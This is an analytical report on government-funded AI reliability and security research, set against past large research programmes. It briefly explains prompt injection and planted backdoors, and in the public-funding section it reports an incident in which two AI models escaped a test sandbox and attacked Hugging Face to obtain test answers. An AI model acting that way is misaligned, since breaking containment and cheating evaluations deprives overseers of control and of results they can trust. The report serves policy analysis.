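# Will research on AI reliability and security deliver? Evidence from government-funded research

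## What the research promises and why governments fund it

Research on AI reliability and security aims to make AI systems do what their operators intend, even when someone is trying to make them fail. AI companies and universities do most of this research. Governments fund some of it, and since 2025 officials, legislators and think tanks in the United States and Britain have launched or proposed several programmes to fund more. Judging whether this money will solve the problems requires knowing exactly what the sponsors have promised.

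### Terms

Reliability is how consistently an AI system does its job across repeated tries, small changes of input and new conditions. Small failure rates add up quickly in an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will finish a twenty-step task correctly about 36% of the time. Checking only the end result can miss serious mistakes. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent that might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way.

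Security is how well an AI system keeps working as intended when someone tries to manipulate, corrupt or steal it. The definition includes theft because a thief who copies a model's "weights", the file of numbers that makes up the model, can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere.

Adversarial robustness, a part of security, is a model's resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to make it fail. A few stickers on a stop sign may lead a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. A string of gibberish at the end of a request may get a chatbot to give instructions it would otherwise refuse.

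In a prompt injection, an AI system reads text from an outside source, such as a web page, and treats it as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger. If the assistant forwards them, the attack has worked without the attacker needing access to the user's computer.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless the user mentions a certain company, in which case it leaves a security hole. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

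Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. Suppose a model is very good at spotting pneumonia in X-rays. Interpretability work might show that it relies on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, and doctors would then know to expect the model to be less accurate at other hospitals.

An AI system can fail even when no one is attacking it. Research that makes these accidents rare may do nothing against an attacker who can search for the one input in a million that still causes a failure.

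A research programme can also succeed at one level and fail at the next. Its output is the papers, software, tests and trained students it produces. Adoption is whether anyone uses them, and the outcome is whether the problem shrinks. If a university team publishes a filter for malicious emails and two large email providers build it into their assistants, the output is good and the adoption excellent. But if attackers reword their emails within a month and steal as much as before, the problem hasn't shrunk. A programme underdelivers when it fails at that last level, even if it produced useful things along the way. This standard is demanding, but sponsors point to outcomes when they ask for funds. A programme that misses it hasn't necessarily wasted its money, since the next team may need what the first one learned.

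### What the sponsors have promised

The main American promise comes from one sentence in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended a technology development programme to advance interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The plan gave the lead to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, working with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing and standards in advanced AI. The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or performance target. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that the plan's recommendations have no legal force.

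On 1 June 2026 the agencies announced a programme called AI Forge. According to the launch statement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme is meant to hasten the development of AI that resists attack, makes sense to the people who operate it and behaves much more dependably when the stakes are high. Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose its topics.

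DARPA's *AI Forge* report, the guide for applicants, covers those topics in fifteen research challenges, grouped into three thrusts: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA uses "control" broadly, for techniques that make AI systems reliably carry out human intent. Under interpretability, for example, DARPA wants to turn recent academic work on the causes of model behaviour into tools that operators can use to predict, explain and audit a model in critical settings. Under control, it wants tests whose results credibly predict how an agent will perform in real use. Under robustness, it wants systems that withstand backdoors and poisoned training data even when the data set is too large for anyone to vouch for.

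DARPA has funded work on explainable and attack-resistant AI before, so these challenges are not new to it. They differ in how much progress would count as success. DARPA concedes that guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale data is "likely intractable", so it asks researchers to find ways to limit the damage from poisoned data. Against attackers who learn and adapt, the goal is to make attacks harder, which even a modest improvement would achieve. For groups of cooperating agents, though, DARPA wants systems that are "architecturally incapable of being manipulated" into catastrophic failures. Meeting that goal would require a guarantee, which security engineers rarely give.

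AI Forge funds small, short projects. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), a letter to universities from DARPA's manager for the programme, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to one year. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million each, plus computing costs, according to the programme's web portal (GovSignals, *About AI Forge*). In August 2026 the portal listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, about what one would expect two months after launch. Neither the launch statement nor the guide gives a total budget. The design suits quick trials of many ideas better than a problem that takes one team five years, unless the team keeps winning new awards.

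Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a smaller scheme in S. 3336, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), which they introduced in the U.S. Senate on 3 December 2025. The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to start at least one prize competition for interpretability and one for adversarial robustness within 270 days of enactment. The robustness prize would be for capable models that can withstand attack in at least one high-impact, high-risk application. The bill authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year for both competitions together, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. PolicySoup, a bill tracker, still listed the bill as in committee in September 2026. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

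*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposed a similar program a year before AI Forge. It called for a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, led by DARPA and NSF. Its priorities differ from DARPA's. Kraprayoon wanted research on how new capabilities emerge as models grow, how to protect hardware and model weights, and what happens when many agents interact. The memo also proposed a fellowship for young researchers costing about $40 million a year, including grants, or a $5–10 million pilot if Congress offered no new money. It suggested that agencies could meanwhile move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to security and assurance.

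It is hard to say how much government funding already goes to this research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates that about 10–15% of the AI funding from NSF's computing directorate in 2018–2022 went to interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy combined, with about 6% going to robustness and about 2% to interpretability. These figures are rough because the analysts sorted a random sample of 100 grant abstracts a year by hand, and many of those turned out not to concern AI. Government strategy papers put growing weight on trustworthy AI over those years, but the analysts found no sign that the share of funding for these topics rose.

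Britain's main effort is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute announced in July 2025 with a fund of about £15 million and several outside partners, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. It funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. This overlaps more with DARPA's work on control than with its work on attackers. All of these sums are far smaller than the budget of a proposed $10 billion programme that the research organisation RAND has analysed.

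### The centre that would measure progress

CAISI has a part in AI Forge, and because it tests frontier models, it is the obvious American body to judge whether they are getting more reliable or harder to attack, but it is very small. IFP puts its funding at about $15 million a year, counting $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026 and a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press gives $10 million, apparently leaving out the loan, and says that is about an eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart gets.

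IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Action Plan assigns to it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The President's budget request for fiscal 2027 is $27 million. IFP based its estimate on staff numbers, at about $350,000 per technical employee including overheads, and checked it against similar bodies such as the British institute. IFP is campaigning for a bigger centre, and a stricter reading of the plan would give a lower estimate. IFP thinks even the $26 million version would lack the staff to collaborate with DARPA, yet CAISI has less than that today and is already a named partner in AI Forge.

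The centre's standing is also unsettled. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In October 2026 President Trump told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News's *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

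That same month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report by The Information. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Some people think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that its findings will change to suit the AI industry. For anyone trying to judge whether the research is paying off, the lack of publication matters more than which office the centre reports to, because they can't use test results that nobody outside government can read.

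### Why public money

The standard argument for public funding of research comes from the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). Knowledge is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, so a firm that pays for research may capture only part of its value. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to the firm that does it and $30 million to everybody else. Society would gain from the project, but the firm would lose $6 million by doing it. Nelson stressed that firms underfund basic research the most, because nobody can tell in advance whose products it will help. Arrow added that research is risky and that firms have no good way to insure themselves against its failure.

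Much AI security research fits this description. A general defence against prompt injection would be useful to every developer, and once it was published, developers could use it at almost no cost. DARPA argues more narrowly that armed forces and intelligence agencies need AI that can meet strict certification standards, work with old infrastructure and act safely in life-or-death situations, and that meeting these needs has no immediate commercial payoff.

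The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a broader case for public funding in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*. The title refers to a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking skills, broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face to get the test answers. ARI gives two reasons why research on dependable AI lags behind. Competition pushes companies to invest in more capable models, and the research is exceptionally difficult even for a company that wants to do it. Public money can remove the problem of incentives, but it buys less progress if the research is difficult, so ARI's case for spending is also partly a warning about what the spending will achieve.

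Nelson and Arrow wrote about research in general. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out the incentives in a simplified AI market. One provider rents out a language model to several competing firms; the running example is travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot misbehaves, it is the agency that pays, in lost reputation or fines. Events run in a fixed order:

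1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for itself.
4. The firms compete for customers.

More safety data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns.

The travel agencies turn out to invest more in safety than would be best for the profits of the industry as a whole. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and so lets it take business from its rivals. The agency counts that business as a gain, although for the industry much of it has only changed hands. The provider is in the opposite position. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it earns only as much of that benefit as it can bargain into its fees. Take the case where the agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own. Tsoy's formulas then give

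$$\frac{n^{*}}{n^{\text{opt}}}=\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

Here $n^{*}$ is the level of safety training the provider chooses, $n^{\text{opt}}$ is the best level for the industry, $\phi$ is the provider's bargaining power (from 0 to 1), and $\rho$ measures how well its general training carries over to the agencies' specific tasks. If $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both one half, the provider supplies a quarter of the level that is best for the industry. Such a shortfall is possible but not certain. Where the provider does all the safety training itself, competition between the agencies pushes its spending up and can eliminate the shortfall.

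The model gives only limited support for public research funding. It covers errors that more data of a known kind would reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the methods already exist, whereas AI Forge is meant to find them. A subsidy to the provider helps in the model, but so do fines and minimum safety standards, which cost the taxpayer little but cut profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Tsoy therefore gives a reason to address incentives, but doesn't model grants to universities, which are one possible way to do so.

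Kraprayoon accepts much of the objection that AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their products dependable. Companies will fix failures that customers see and courts might punish, such as bad customer service or car crashes, and they need good security to sell to regulated industries. In Kraprayoon's view, they neglect work that no customer demands: costly basic research on how capabilities emerge, defence against hostile states, and prevention of failures that arise among many agents, where nobody knows who is liable.

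That line seems sensible, but it is slightly awkward for AI Forge. Agents that fall for prompt injection or behave unpredictably are already a problem for paying customers, and a company that fixed either fault would have a valuable product. Public money in those areas therefore pays partly for work that companies would have done anyway. DARPA says its projects will complement commercial research and reduce the risk of hard problems enough for companies to start investing in them. That may be right, but the programme's benefit is then the change in what companies do, which is much harder to observe than a list of projects.

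### Which promises anyone can check

A promise is easy to check if it comes with a measure, a level to reach and a date. S. 3336 requires the competitions to start within 270 days of enactment and the Secretary to report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first one. But the bill sets no level to reach, and it leaves the judging criteria to the Secretary. CAISI's budget is public, but it measures funding rather than results. The Alignment Project's goal has no agreed measure.

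Many parts of AI Forge can be checked, but they concern output or procedure. Projects run for twelve months and end with a demonstration, teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, and DARPA will revisit the list of challenges every six months. None of the fifteen challenges has a numerical target, and revising the list twice a year makes it easy to drop a hard problem quietly. DARPA writes that it will measure success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership with shared tools, standards and benchmarks, which are measures of output and adoption.

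*AI Forge*, DARPA's programme page, gives a stranger hypothesis, that research in the three thrusts can speed up the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies. Agencies could adopt much more AI without the AI becoming any more reliable, so the hypothesis could come true even if the programme underdelivers.

DARPA could easily write a checkable goal, for instance that by June 2028 skilled outside attackers with a week to prepare should succeed in fewer than one in a hundred attempts to hijack an agent on a named set of tasks. It has a reasonable excuse for not having done so yet. Two of its fifteen challenges are to invent credible ways to measure robustness and to predict how agents will perform, and DARPA says that today's static benchmarks don't predict real-world performance. A numerical target set on those benchmarks would reward teams for passing tests that DARPA itself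 doesn't trust.

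## Large public research programmes that missed their targets

Governments have set more ambitious research targets than any in AI Forge, sometimes with deadlines. Six well-known programmes missed their targets: the search for an AIDS vaccine, the war on cancer, the US national Alzheimer's plan, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, the EU's Human Brain Project and the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation. All six started with political support and large budgets, so these aren't enough to ensure that a programme meets its targets.

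### Three diseases

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. In her statement, which one of her officials sent to colleagues (McGinnis, 1984), she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". Many people remember this as a promise of a vaccine within two years. The first American trial began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. The science journalist Judith Randal doubted Heckler's account at the time, in a column for MIT Technology Review.

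In his *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland* (1997), President Clinton recalled Kennedy's promise to reach the Moon and called on the country to develop an AIDS vaccine within ten years. He said there were no guarantees, but then said the only question left was when a vaccine would come. The head of the American vaccine effort thought the timetable optimistic, according to *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S* (1997).

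In 2007, the deadline year, researchers stopped vaccinating people in a large trial called STEP because the vaccine wasn't working. Later analysis suggested that it might have raised the risk of infection for some men. *Show Us The Money* (Warren and Hannah, 2023) lists nine vaccine trials that ended between 2003 and 2023, with about 42,500 participants in all. Only one, in Thailand, found any protection, a modest 31% reduction in infections, and a similar vaccine later failed in South Africa.

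The yearly figures in AVAC's *HIV Prevention Research & Development Investments 2021* (2023) add up to about $17 billion spent on HIV vaccine research worldwide from 2000 to 2021, including $5 billion by the end of 2007. The US government provided 80% of the money spent in 2021. There is still no vaccine. *The State of HIV Prevention* (Kumwenda, 2026) reports that a vaccine is not close, and that a trial of two injected antibodies, of the kind researchers want a vaccine to produce, failed to reduce infections.

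The best explanation for the failure to develop an HIV vaccine is the virus itself. Most vaccines against viruses imitate the immunity people develop when they recover from an infection. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* explains that this method fails for HIV because the natural immune response doesn't protect people from it. The virus also mutates quickly, so antibodies that stop one strain often don't stop others. Early designers of HIV vaccines borrowed their approach from the then-new hepatitis B vaccine, which used a single protein from the surface of that virus. According to *Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development*, researchers underestimated how complex the job would be.

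Lack of money explains much less. *HIV vaccine research funding faces an uncertain future* (Abboud, 2025) reports that the government's infectious disease institute decided in 2025 to stop funding two research consortia that had each received $129 million over seven years. *New US HIV research plan* (Collins, 2026) describes a new federal plan that also moves away from basic and clinical science. These decisions may delay a vaccine, but they came almost two decades after Clinton's deadline.

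Defenders of AIDS research can point to the treatments it produced. The number of people taking HIV drugs rose from 7.7 million in 2010 to 29.8 million in 2022, according to Healio's *Study* (2024). A newer drug, lenacapavir, prevents infection with two injections a year. Kumwenda describes a follow-up study in which nobody caught HIV. Wes Sundquist, whose discoveries led to lenacapavir, credits the drug to sustained basic research, according to Think Global Health.

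These results are excellent, but they are a better argument for AIDS research in general than for the search for a vaccine. By AVAC's figures, funders spent about $11 billion on HIV vaccine research from 2009 to 2021 and only $1 billion on research into preventive drugs. The $1 billion understates the cost of developing the drugs, because companies had already developed several of them as treatments. Still, the research into preventive drugs has produced effective ones, while the vaccine research has not produced an effective vaccine.

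A better defence of the vaccine programme is that it contributed to COVID-19 vaccines. Clinton's pledge led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a vaccine centre, which he dedicated in 1999, according to the Clinton White House. Two decades later that centre helped to design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Dennis Burton told Abboud that HIV vaccine research was a major reason why COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly, though he has an obvious interest in saying so because he leads one of the consortia that lost their funding.

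The war on cancer had a vaguer goal. In 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon, and in December he signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute more money and independence. The Act set no date for a cure, although some of its supporters hoped for one by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. In 2003 the institute, under its director Andrew von Eschenbach, adopted the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He said that this didn't require a cure for every cancer, since doctors might turn many into diseases that people live with.

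About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. The institute had already spent $105 billion by 2009, according to Gina Kolata of the New York Times. The cancer death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, rose until 1991 and then fell by 26% by 2015. By 2022 it was 34% below its peak, and the American Cancer Society estimates that about 4.5 million fewer people had died than if the rate had stayed at that peak.

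That is a large benefit, but the search for cures produced only part of it. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975–2020* (Goddard et al., 2024) used models of five common cancers to estimate that these efforts had together prevented 5.9 million deaths. Prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of them, and the decline in smoking alone for almost 3.5 million. Scientists had shown well before 1971 that smoking causes lung cancer, and taxes, smoking bans and public campaigns then did much to reduce smoking. Better treatment prevented around 1.2 million deaths, so the war on cancer did help, but it fell far short of what von Eschenbach had promised.

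Cancer was harder to cure than the people fighting it expected in 1971 because it is hundreds of diseases with different genetic causes, which biologists knew almost nothing about. The National Cancer Institute was also spending heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancer. The search found few, but it helped to build the methods that scientists used a decade later to identify HIV. When US health secretary Margaret Heckler announced the AIDS virus in 1984, she described it as a variant of a known human cancer virus.

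The Alzheimer's plan had the clearest deadline of the three. In May 2012, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set the goal to "prevent and effectively treat" Alzheimer's disease and related dementias by 2025. The plan's latest update, HHS's *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), says that Alzheimer's is "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". Elsewhere it states the goal as preventing *or* effectively treating the disease, which would be easier, but HHS doesn't claim to have met that goal either.

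NIH's annual spending on dementia research rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *National Alzheimer's Project*, a June 2026 review by Congress's audit office. Yearly figures from HHS total $24.6 billion for 2015 to 2024, with about 70% of that in the last five years. A new drug usually takes more than a decade to get from the laboratory to patients, so much of the money came too late to produce a treatment by 2025. The late funding is a fair excuse for the researchers, but less so for those who kept the 2025 target.

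Research did produce blood tests that help doctors diagnose the disease without a brain scan or spinal tap, and two drugs that slow it in its early stages. Both drugs are antibodies that clear amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. How much they help patients is disputed. Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* summarises a 2026 review of 17 trials of such drugs. The reviewers found a trivial effect on cognition and at best a small one on daily functioning, along with a higher risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain.

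Critics replied that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). They have a point, because an average over mostly failed drugs is weak evidence about the two that won approval. But even those two only slow the decline, which is hard to call effective treatment as the 2012 plan meant it.

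*In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* criticises Alzheimer's researchers for focusing narrowly on amyloid through about 30 years of failed trials. Cochrane recommends that future research look at other mechanisms. The drug diranersen, for example, targets a different protein, tau. In November 2026, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reported that patients on one dose had declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who had started on a placebo. The difference was about one point on an 18-point scale, and a larger trial has yet to confirm this mid-stage result.

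If diranersen's results hold up, they will suggest that a broader search could have found a better treatment sooner. Yet the only approved drugs that slow Alzheimer's came out of amyloid research, and nobody has found a cure by another route. The narrow focus probably delayed progress by some years, but the difficulty of the disease is a bigger reason the research missed its target.

GAO also criticises the plan's management. HHS never divided the 2025 goal into interim goals with measures, numbers and dates. For several years it published an appendix with targets for some activities, then dropped it because it was too much work and few people seemed interested. In 2025 it paused meetings of the plan's advisory council and dismissed 11 of the 12 outside members. Better targets might have shown by about 2018 that the plan was far behind, when there was still time to change the mix of research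 or the deadline.

### Two computing projects and a fuel company

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge and hold conversations in ordinary language. The planners wanted machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. They also set a speed target of between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second. An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding from two stored facts that a third is true.

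The government spent more than $400 million over ten years. By 1992 the project had built working prototypes that reached roughly the lower end of the speed target, but had not delivered the translation or the conversation. Few companies wanted what it had built. That June, Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times that the ministry was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

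The project's leaders had chosen logic programming at the outset, a style in which the user states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. They then designed special hardware to run such programs fast. Meanwhile American firms kept making ordinary processors faster and cheaper. By the late 1980s a customer could run much the same programs on a standard workstation, and buyers were about to stop buying specialised machines.

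The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, replied that outsiders had exaggerated its aims from the beginning. Supporters could also point to the Japanese computer scientists it trained and to its early work on parallel computing, in which many processors share a task. Both claims are reasonable, but the translation target came from the project's own planning documents, so outsiders were not solely responsible for the high expectations.

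The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. When the European Commission chose the project, it made the looser promise of a research facility for building the most detailed model of the brain, which would eventually lead to personalised treatments. The sponsors first spoke of a budget of more than €1 billion. The final cost was about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million.

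In 2014, within a year of the project's start, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining about its management and narrow scope, after its leaders had cut back research on cognition. A mediator largely agreed with them in 2015, and Markram lost control of the project. The new leaders put less weight on simulating a whole brain and more on tools that many laboratories could use.

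The project ended without simulating a human brain. It did produce a detailed digital atlas of the brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, and computers whose chips imitate some features of nerve cells. Researchers had also modelled individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and were testing these models in a French trial. Defenders regard these tools as the project's real achievement. They may be right, but ordinary research grants might have paid for most of the tools without anyone promising to simulate a brain.

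Bad management did real damage, but the original idea would have failed anyway. Neuroscientists don't know which details of a brain a simulation has to include or how to check that it works like a real brain, and they can't find out just by using a larger computer.

The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation failed for a different reason. Congress created it in 1980, after two oil crises, to help companies make fuel from coal and oil shale. The law set a goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. Congress planned to provide up to $88 billion in stages, beginning with about $20 billion. Most of this was meant for loan and price guarantees for commercial plants, so the corporation did much less research than the other programmes.

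The price American refiners paid for oil fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to around $15 in 1986, too low for synthetic fuel to make commercial sense. The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation was also badly managed. Senior officials resigned amid allegations of conflicts of interest, and for part of 1984 its board had too few members to make decisions. The corporation closed in April 1986, before its first deadline, after supporting only a handful of projects and spending a small fraction of the planned money. One of those projects, the Cool Water plant in California, showed that a power station could run on gas made from coal with relatively little pollution.

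The corporation was years away from being ready to make fuel when prices rose. This weakens its defenders' argument that it was like fire insurance, which hasn't failed just because the house didn't burn down. Closing it was probably right, because its fuel was meant to protect the country from expensive oil, and by 1986 oil was cheap.

### Sorting the causes

Anyone can say after a programme fails that the problem was too hard, so it helps to check whether somebody else solved the same problem at about the same time by another route. Nobody has an effective AIDS vaccine, a cure for Alzheimer's or a simulated human brain, even though companies and other governments have tried. That suggests that these problems were hard and that a better choice of approach would not have been enough. By contrast, South Africa was already making large amounts of fuel from coal in the 1980s, so the chemistry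 does not explain the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's failure.

The Fifth Generation project chose its hardware badly, but it would have missed its most exciting targets even with better choices. Rivals that stuck to ordinary processors built fast, useful computers. No one, however, had machines that could translate or converse well in 1992, and those arrived decades later by methods that owed little to logic programming.

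| Programme | Main cause of the miss | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS vaccine | Problem harder than thought | Early designs copied the hepatitis B vaccine |
| War on cancer | Problem harder than thought | Heavy early spending on cancer viruses |
| Alzheimer's plan | Problem harder than thought | Narrow focus on amyloid; late money; no interim targets |
| Fifth Generation | One approach backed too heavily | Ordinary chips improved; industry left the results unused |
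| Human Brain Project | Problem harder than thought | Poor management; early focus on simulation |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Circumstances changed | Poor management |

The table lists poor management only as a contributing cause. It is the easiest fault to spot from outside, which may be why auditors and journalists write so much about it. In the Alzheimer's plan and the Human Brain Project, poor management made a hard problem somewhat worse.

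Failure to use results isn't the main cause of any of the six misses either, but it does limit what the successful by-products achieve. IAVI (2025), a non-profit group that develops vaccines, notes that 1.3 million people caught HIV in 2024, more than three times the United Nations target for 2025. It partly blames limited access to testing, prevention and treatment. The drugs work, but many people who need them don't get them. The fall in lung cancer deaths was similarly delayed because people kept smoking for decades after scientists had found the danger.

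These causes call for different remedies. If the main danger is backing one approach too heavily, a funder can spread the money. AI Forge does this to some extent, with fifteen challenges and many small projects. Spreading the money helps less when every approach is hard, as HIV researchers found with one vaccine design after another. If good results go unused, more research won't help much.

### Three programmes that met their targets

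In May 1961, Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA did it in July 1969, and the Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, before adjusting for inflation. The engineering was very difficult, but engineers already had rockets that reached orbit, and they knew the physics of getting to the Moon. They could also test the parts separately and then together, on flights that went a little further each time.

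The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA in fifteen years for about $3 billion. It finished in 2003, two years early and slightly under budget. Scientists had been able to read short pieces of DNA since the 1970s, so the project mainly had to make a working method much faster and cheaper. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, the most repetitive parts, which another group completed in 2022.

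The project's success also depends on the promise used to judge it. When Clinton celebrated the first draft in 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. It has helped with many, especially cancers and rare inherited conditions, but it hasn't yet brought a revolution for most diseases. The scientists met a target for output, but the project would count as a failure if Congress had funded it to achieve Clinton's outcome by 2003.

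Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, aimed to have the first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine available by January 2021. Regulators authorised one vaccine on 11 December 2020 and another a week later. The programme had a budget of up to about $18 billion and supported several vaccines built on different technologies. It also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which saved months but wasted some money. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, took no government money for development but had a large advance order.

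Warren and Hannah compare the COVID-19 and HIV vaccine efforts on one timeline. Between early 2020 and early 2023, researchers took COVID-19 vaccines from a genetic sequence to mass use, while three large HIV vaccine trials failed. Both efforts had funding, and some of the same scientists worked on both. But most people's immune systems clear the COVID-19 virus on their own, so COVID-19 vaccine designers had a natural response to imitate.

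Warp Speed did less well at getting the vaccine to people. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but reached about three million. By 2023 about 30% of Americans had not completed a first course, mostly because they didn't want to.

### Nelson's explanation and three rules

Richard Nelson, whose argument for public research funding appeared earlier, also wrote a book about the limits of such funding, *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). He asked why a country that could land men on the Moon couldn't fix the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. Nelson thought a lack of knowledge was a large part of the answer, while many people blamed a lack of will or poor organisation. Engineers knew roughly how to reach the Moon, but nobody knew how to make bad schools good, and people disagreed about what a good school should do. Spending more on research doesn't automatically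 close such gaps in knowledge, because some kinds of know-how advance much faster than others.

Nixon and Clinton both invoked the Moon landing when they asked for cures, for cancer in 1971 and AIDS in 1997. Nelson's argument explains why the comparison misled them. Everybody agreed on the goal, but the know-how was missing. In Operation Warp Speed, making the vaccine was a technical problem like the Moon landing, while persuading people to take it was much more like the social problems of the ghetto. Nelson's argument doesn't explain what happened to the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, where engineers had the know-how but the country stopped needing the product.

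Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and Nelson later turned this thinking into advice for governments. *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008) sets out when research is likely to solve a social problem:

1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to the solution. A vaccine does this, since it protects people in much the same way whoever gives the injection. A method of teaching children to read doesn't, because so much depends on the teacher, the school and the home.
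2. People must be able to judge the effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. The research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

The table applies the rules to all nine programmes. The verdicts are judgements, and a few could go the other way.

| Programme | 1. Cause and effect built in | 2. Clear test | 3. Existing core | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
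| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Met for the first doses |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed |
| AIDS vaccine | Yes | Yes | No | Missed |
| War on cancer | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missed |
| Alzheimer's plan | No | Partly | No | Missed |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | Partly | No | Missed |
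| Human Brain Project | No | No | No | Missed |

The rules fit these cases well. All three successes satisfied them, or nearly did, and five of the six failures broke at least one. The exception is the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which satisfied every rule but still failed. A government can use the rules to judge whether a technology is likely to work, but not whether anyone will still want it in ten years.

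The third rule seems to matter most. The AIDS vaccine easily meets the first two, because a good vaccine would work almost anywhere and researchers can count infections in a trial. It fails only the third, because no one had even a poor vaccine to improve.

The problem with this result is that anyone who fills in the table today knows how the programmes ended. In 1984 a sensible official could have marked the AIDS vaccine "yes" on the third rule as well, since scientists had made vaccines against many viruses and were close to a new one for hepatitis B. They learned only later that this core was useless against HIV. For many years the amyloid theory also looked like a solid base for Alzheimer's drugs. The rule is therefore much harder to apply to a live proposal, which is when a government needs it, than to a finished programme.

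The rules can still help a funder ask better questions about AI research. AI Forge starts at a disadvantage under the second rule, because DARPA lists measuring robustness as an unsolved challenge. Under the third rule, a funder would ask applicants for a defence that already works somewhere, even if only partly, and for evidence that it improves with effort. A proposal without such a defence looks more like Clinton's AIDS vaccine programme than like Apollo, though it may still deserve money.

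### Why nine famous cases give no base rate

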